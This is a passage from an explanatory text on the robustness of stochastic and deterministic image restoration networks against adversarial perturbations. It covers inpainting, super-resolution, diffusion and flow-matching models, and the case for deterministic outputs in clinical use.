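The random numbers supplied to the unpenalised stochastic network barely affected its outputs, which varied by 0.007 per pixel for a single input. The penalised network's outputs varied by 0.105, and its completed faces differed visibly in hair and apparent gender. The unpenalised network was effectively deterministic, and it was nearly as fragile as a truly deterministic network.

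GAN training rewards variety across the whole set of outputs. A network can get this variety by turning random numbers into different faces, or by reacting erratically to small differences between measurements. Ohayon and colleagues suggest that the erratic reaction is easier to learn. The penalty discourages it, so the network has to use the random numbers instead. Ohayon and colleagues therefore recommend the penalty to make samplers more varied as well as more robust. A network that accepts random numbers may still produce nearly the same output each time, which a user can check by restoring the same measurement several times.

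The collapse did not occur on the simple problem of recovering a point in a disk from its horizontal coordinate. Stochastic networks with and without the penalty both had estimated precision and recall above 0.95. Under perturbations of up to 0.001, their outputs moved by root-mean-square distances of 0.0005 with the penalty and 0.0001 without it, compared with 0.0036 for the unpenalised deterministic network. Oddly, the penalised stochastic network was the more sensitive of the two. The 0.0001 figure is suspicious because the value for an exact posterior sampler would be about 0.0006. The search took only four short steps and may have missed the worst perturbations.

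### Super-resolution and SRFlow

Ohayon and colleagues repeated the comparison for super-resolution by factors of 4, 8 and 16 on CelebA and small ImageNet images. The penalised deterministic network had the worst FID at every factor, and the gap widened as the factor grew. This fits the theory because a smaller measurement leaves more possible originals, and a stable deterministic network must leave out more of them. Precision stayed roughly the same, so the missing variety again explains most of the loss. Among the stochastic networks, only the penalised ones produced more varied outputs as the factor grew.

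They also attacked SRFlow, a published super-resolution network not trained to resist attacks. SRFlow is a normalising flow, a network that turns random noise into an image through a series of reversible steps, here guided by the small image. They used the 50-round attack that Choi and colleagues had used on deterministic networks, adapted to find one perturbation that did damage on average over ten seeds.

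SRFlow was much less sensitive than ESRGAN at every budget, although the two have similar perceptual quality. It was about as sensitive as EDSR and most of the other networks trained for accuracy. This result counts against Choi and colleagues' explanation that natural-looking textures in themselves make a network fragile. But as Ohayon and colleagues point out, it does not prove that randomness made the difference, because SRFlow and ESRGAN also differ in design and training. The inpainting experiment is better evidence on that point.

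EDSR is also a modest standard, since attacks with a budget of 8 grey levels changed its output by about 40. A sampler about as robust as EDSR is still far less robust than the perfect sampler in the denoising example, which shrinks every perturbation.

### How to test diffusion and flow-matching methods

Flow-matching models, like diffusion models, turn noise into an image over many steps, but they follow a learned direction at each step. Ohayon and colleagues left diffusion models out of their controlled comparison because the randomness is hard to remove without changing something else. Their results therefore do not show how these models behave under attack.

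Altekrüger and colleagues point out that, under some assumptions, the usual training loss for conditional diffusion models limits the average error of the output distribution, so a well-trained model should be close to the posterior for typical measurements. But the model uses the measurement at every sampling step, so small effects of a change in the measurement can build up. If each of 50 steps multiplies the existing difference by 1.1 and adds a tenth of the change in the measurement, the outputs for one seed can differ by up to 116 times that change. The effects may also partly cancel, and the output distribution may change much less than the output for any single seed.

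A fair test must use the same random numbers for the clean and perturbed inputs, as Hotegni and colleagues do for flow matching. If the model adds noise between steps, that noise must also be the same. Otherwise the test counts ordinary variation between samples as damage from the attack. The attacker also needs gradients through the whole sequence of steps, which take a lot of memory to compute. Shortening the gradient calculation may miss harmful perturbations and make a model look more robust than it is, as gradient masking did for classifiers.

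### The case for a deterministic output

In an appendix to *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff*, Ohayon and colleagues explain why many users still prefer deterministic methods. The radiologist mentioned earlier wants a single repeatable image, and deterministic networks are simpler to train. Combining many samples into one decision also takes time, which a self-driving car may not have.

Ohayon and colleagues argue that there is little point in building a sampler and showing only one of its outputs, because the variety it offers would go unused.

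A restoration method doesn't need a deterministic design to be repeatable, since any sampler with a fixed seed returns the same image every time. But the tradeoff then applies again, as it did for the straight lines y/2 + v. A designer might instead compute the seed by scrambling the digits of the measurement. The results would be repeatable and, over many measurements, would follow the posterior closely, but a change in the last digit would produce a new seed and move the output by about 1. No method can combine stability, repeatability and a very low joint perceptual index.

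For a clinician, the stronger reply is that a single realistic image can hide uncertainty. Suppose that, given the scan, a small detail has a 30 per cent posterior probability of being present. One realistic reconstruction would either show the detail clearly or leave it out, with no sign of doubt. Out of twenty samples, about six would show it. However, this requires twenty restorations instead of one, and someone has to interpret them.

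A user who needs one stable, repeatable image can also choose the posterior mean, which is deterministic and has a Lipschitz constant no larger than the posterior's. Uncertain details then appear as a faint blur, which looks less natural but doesn't make them look more certain than the scan justifies.
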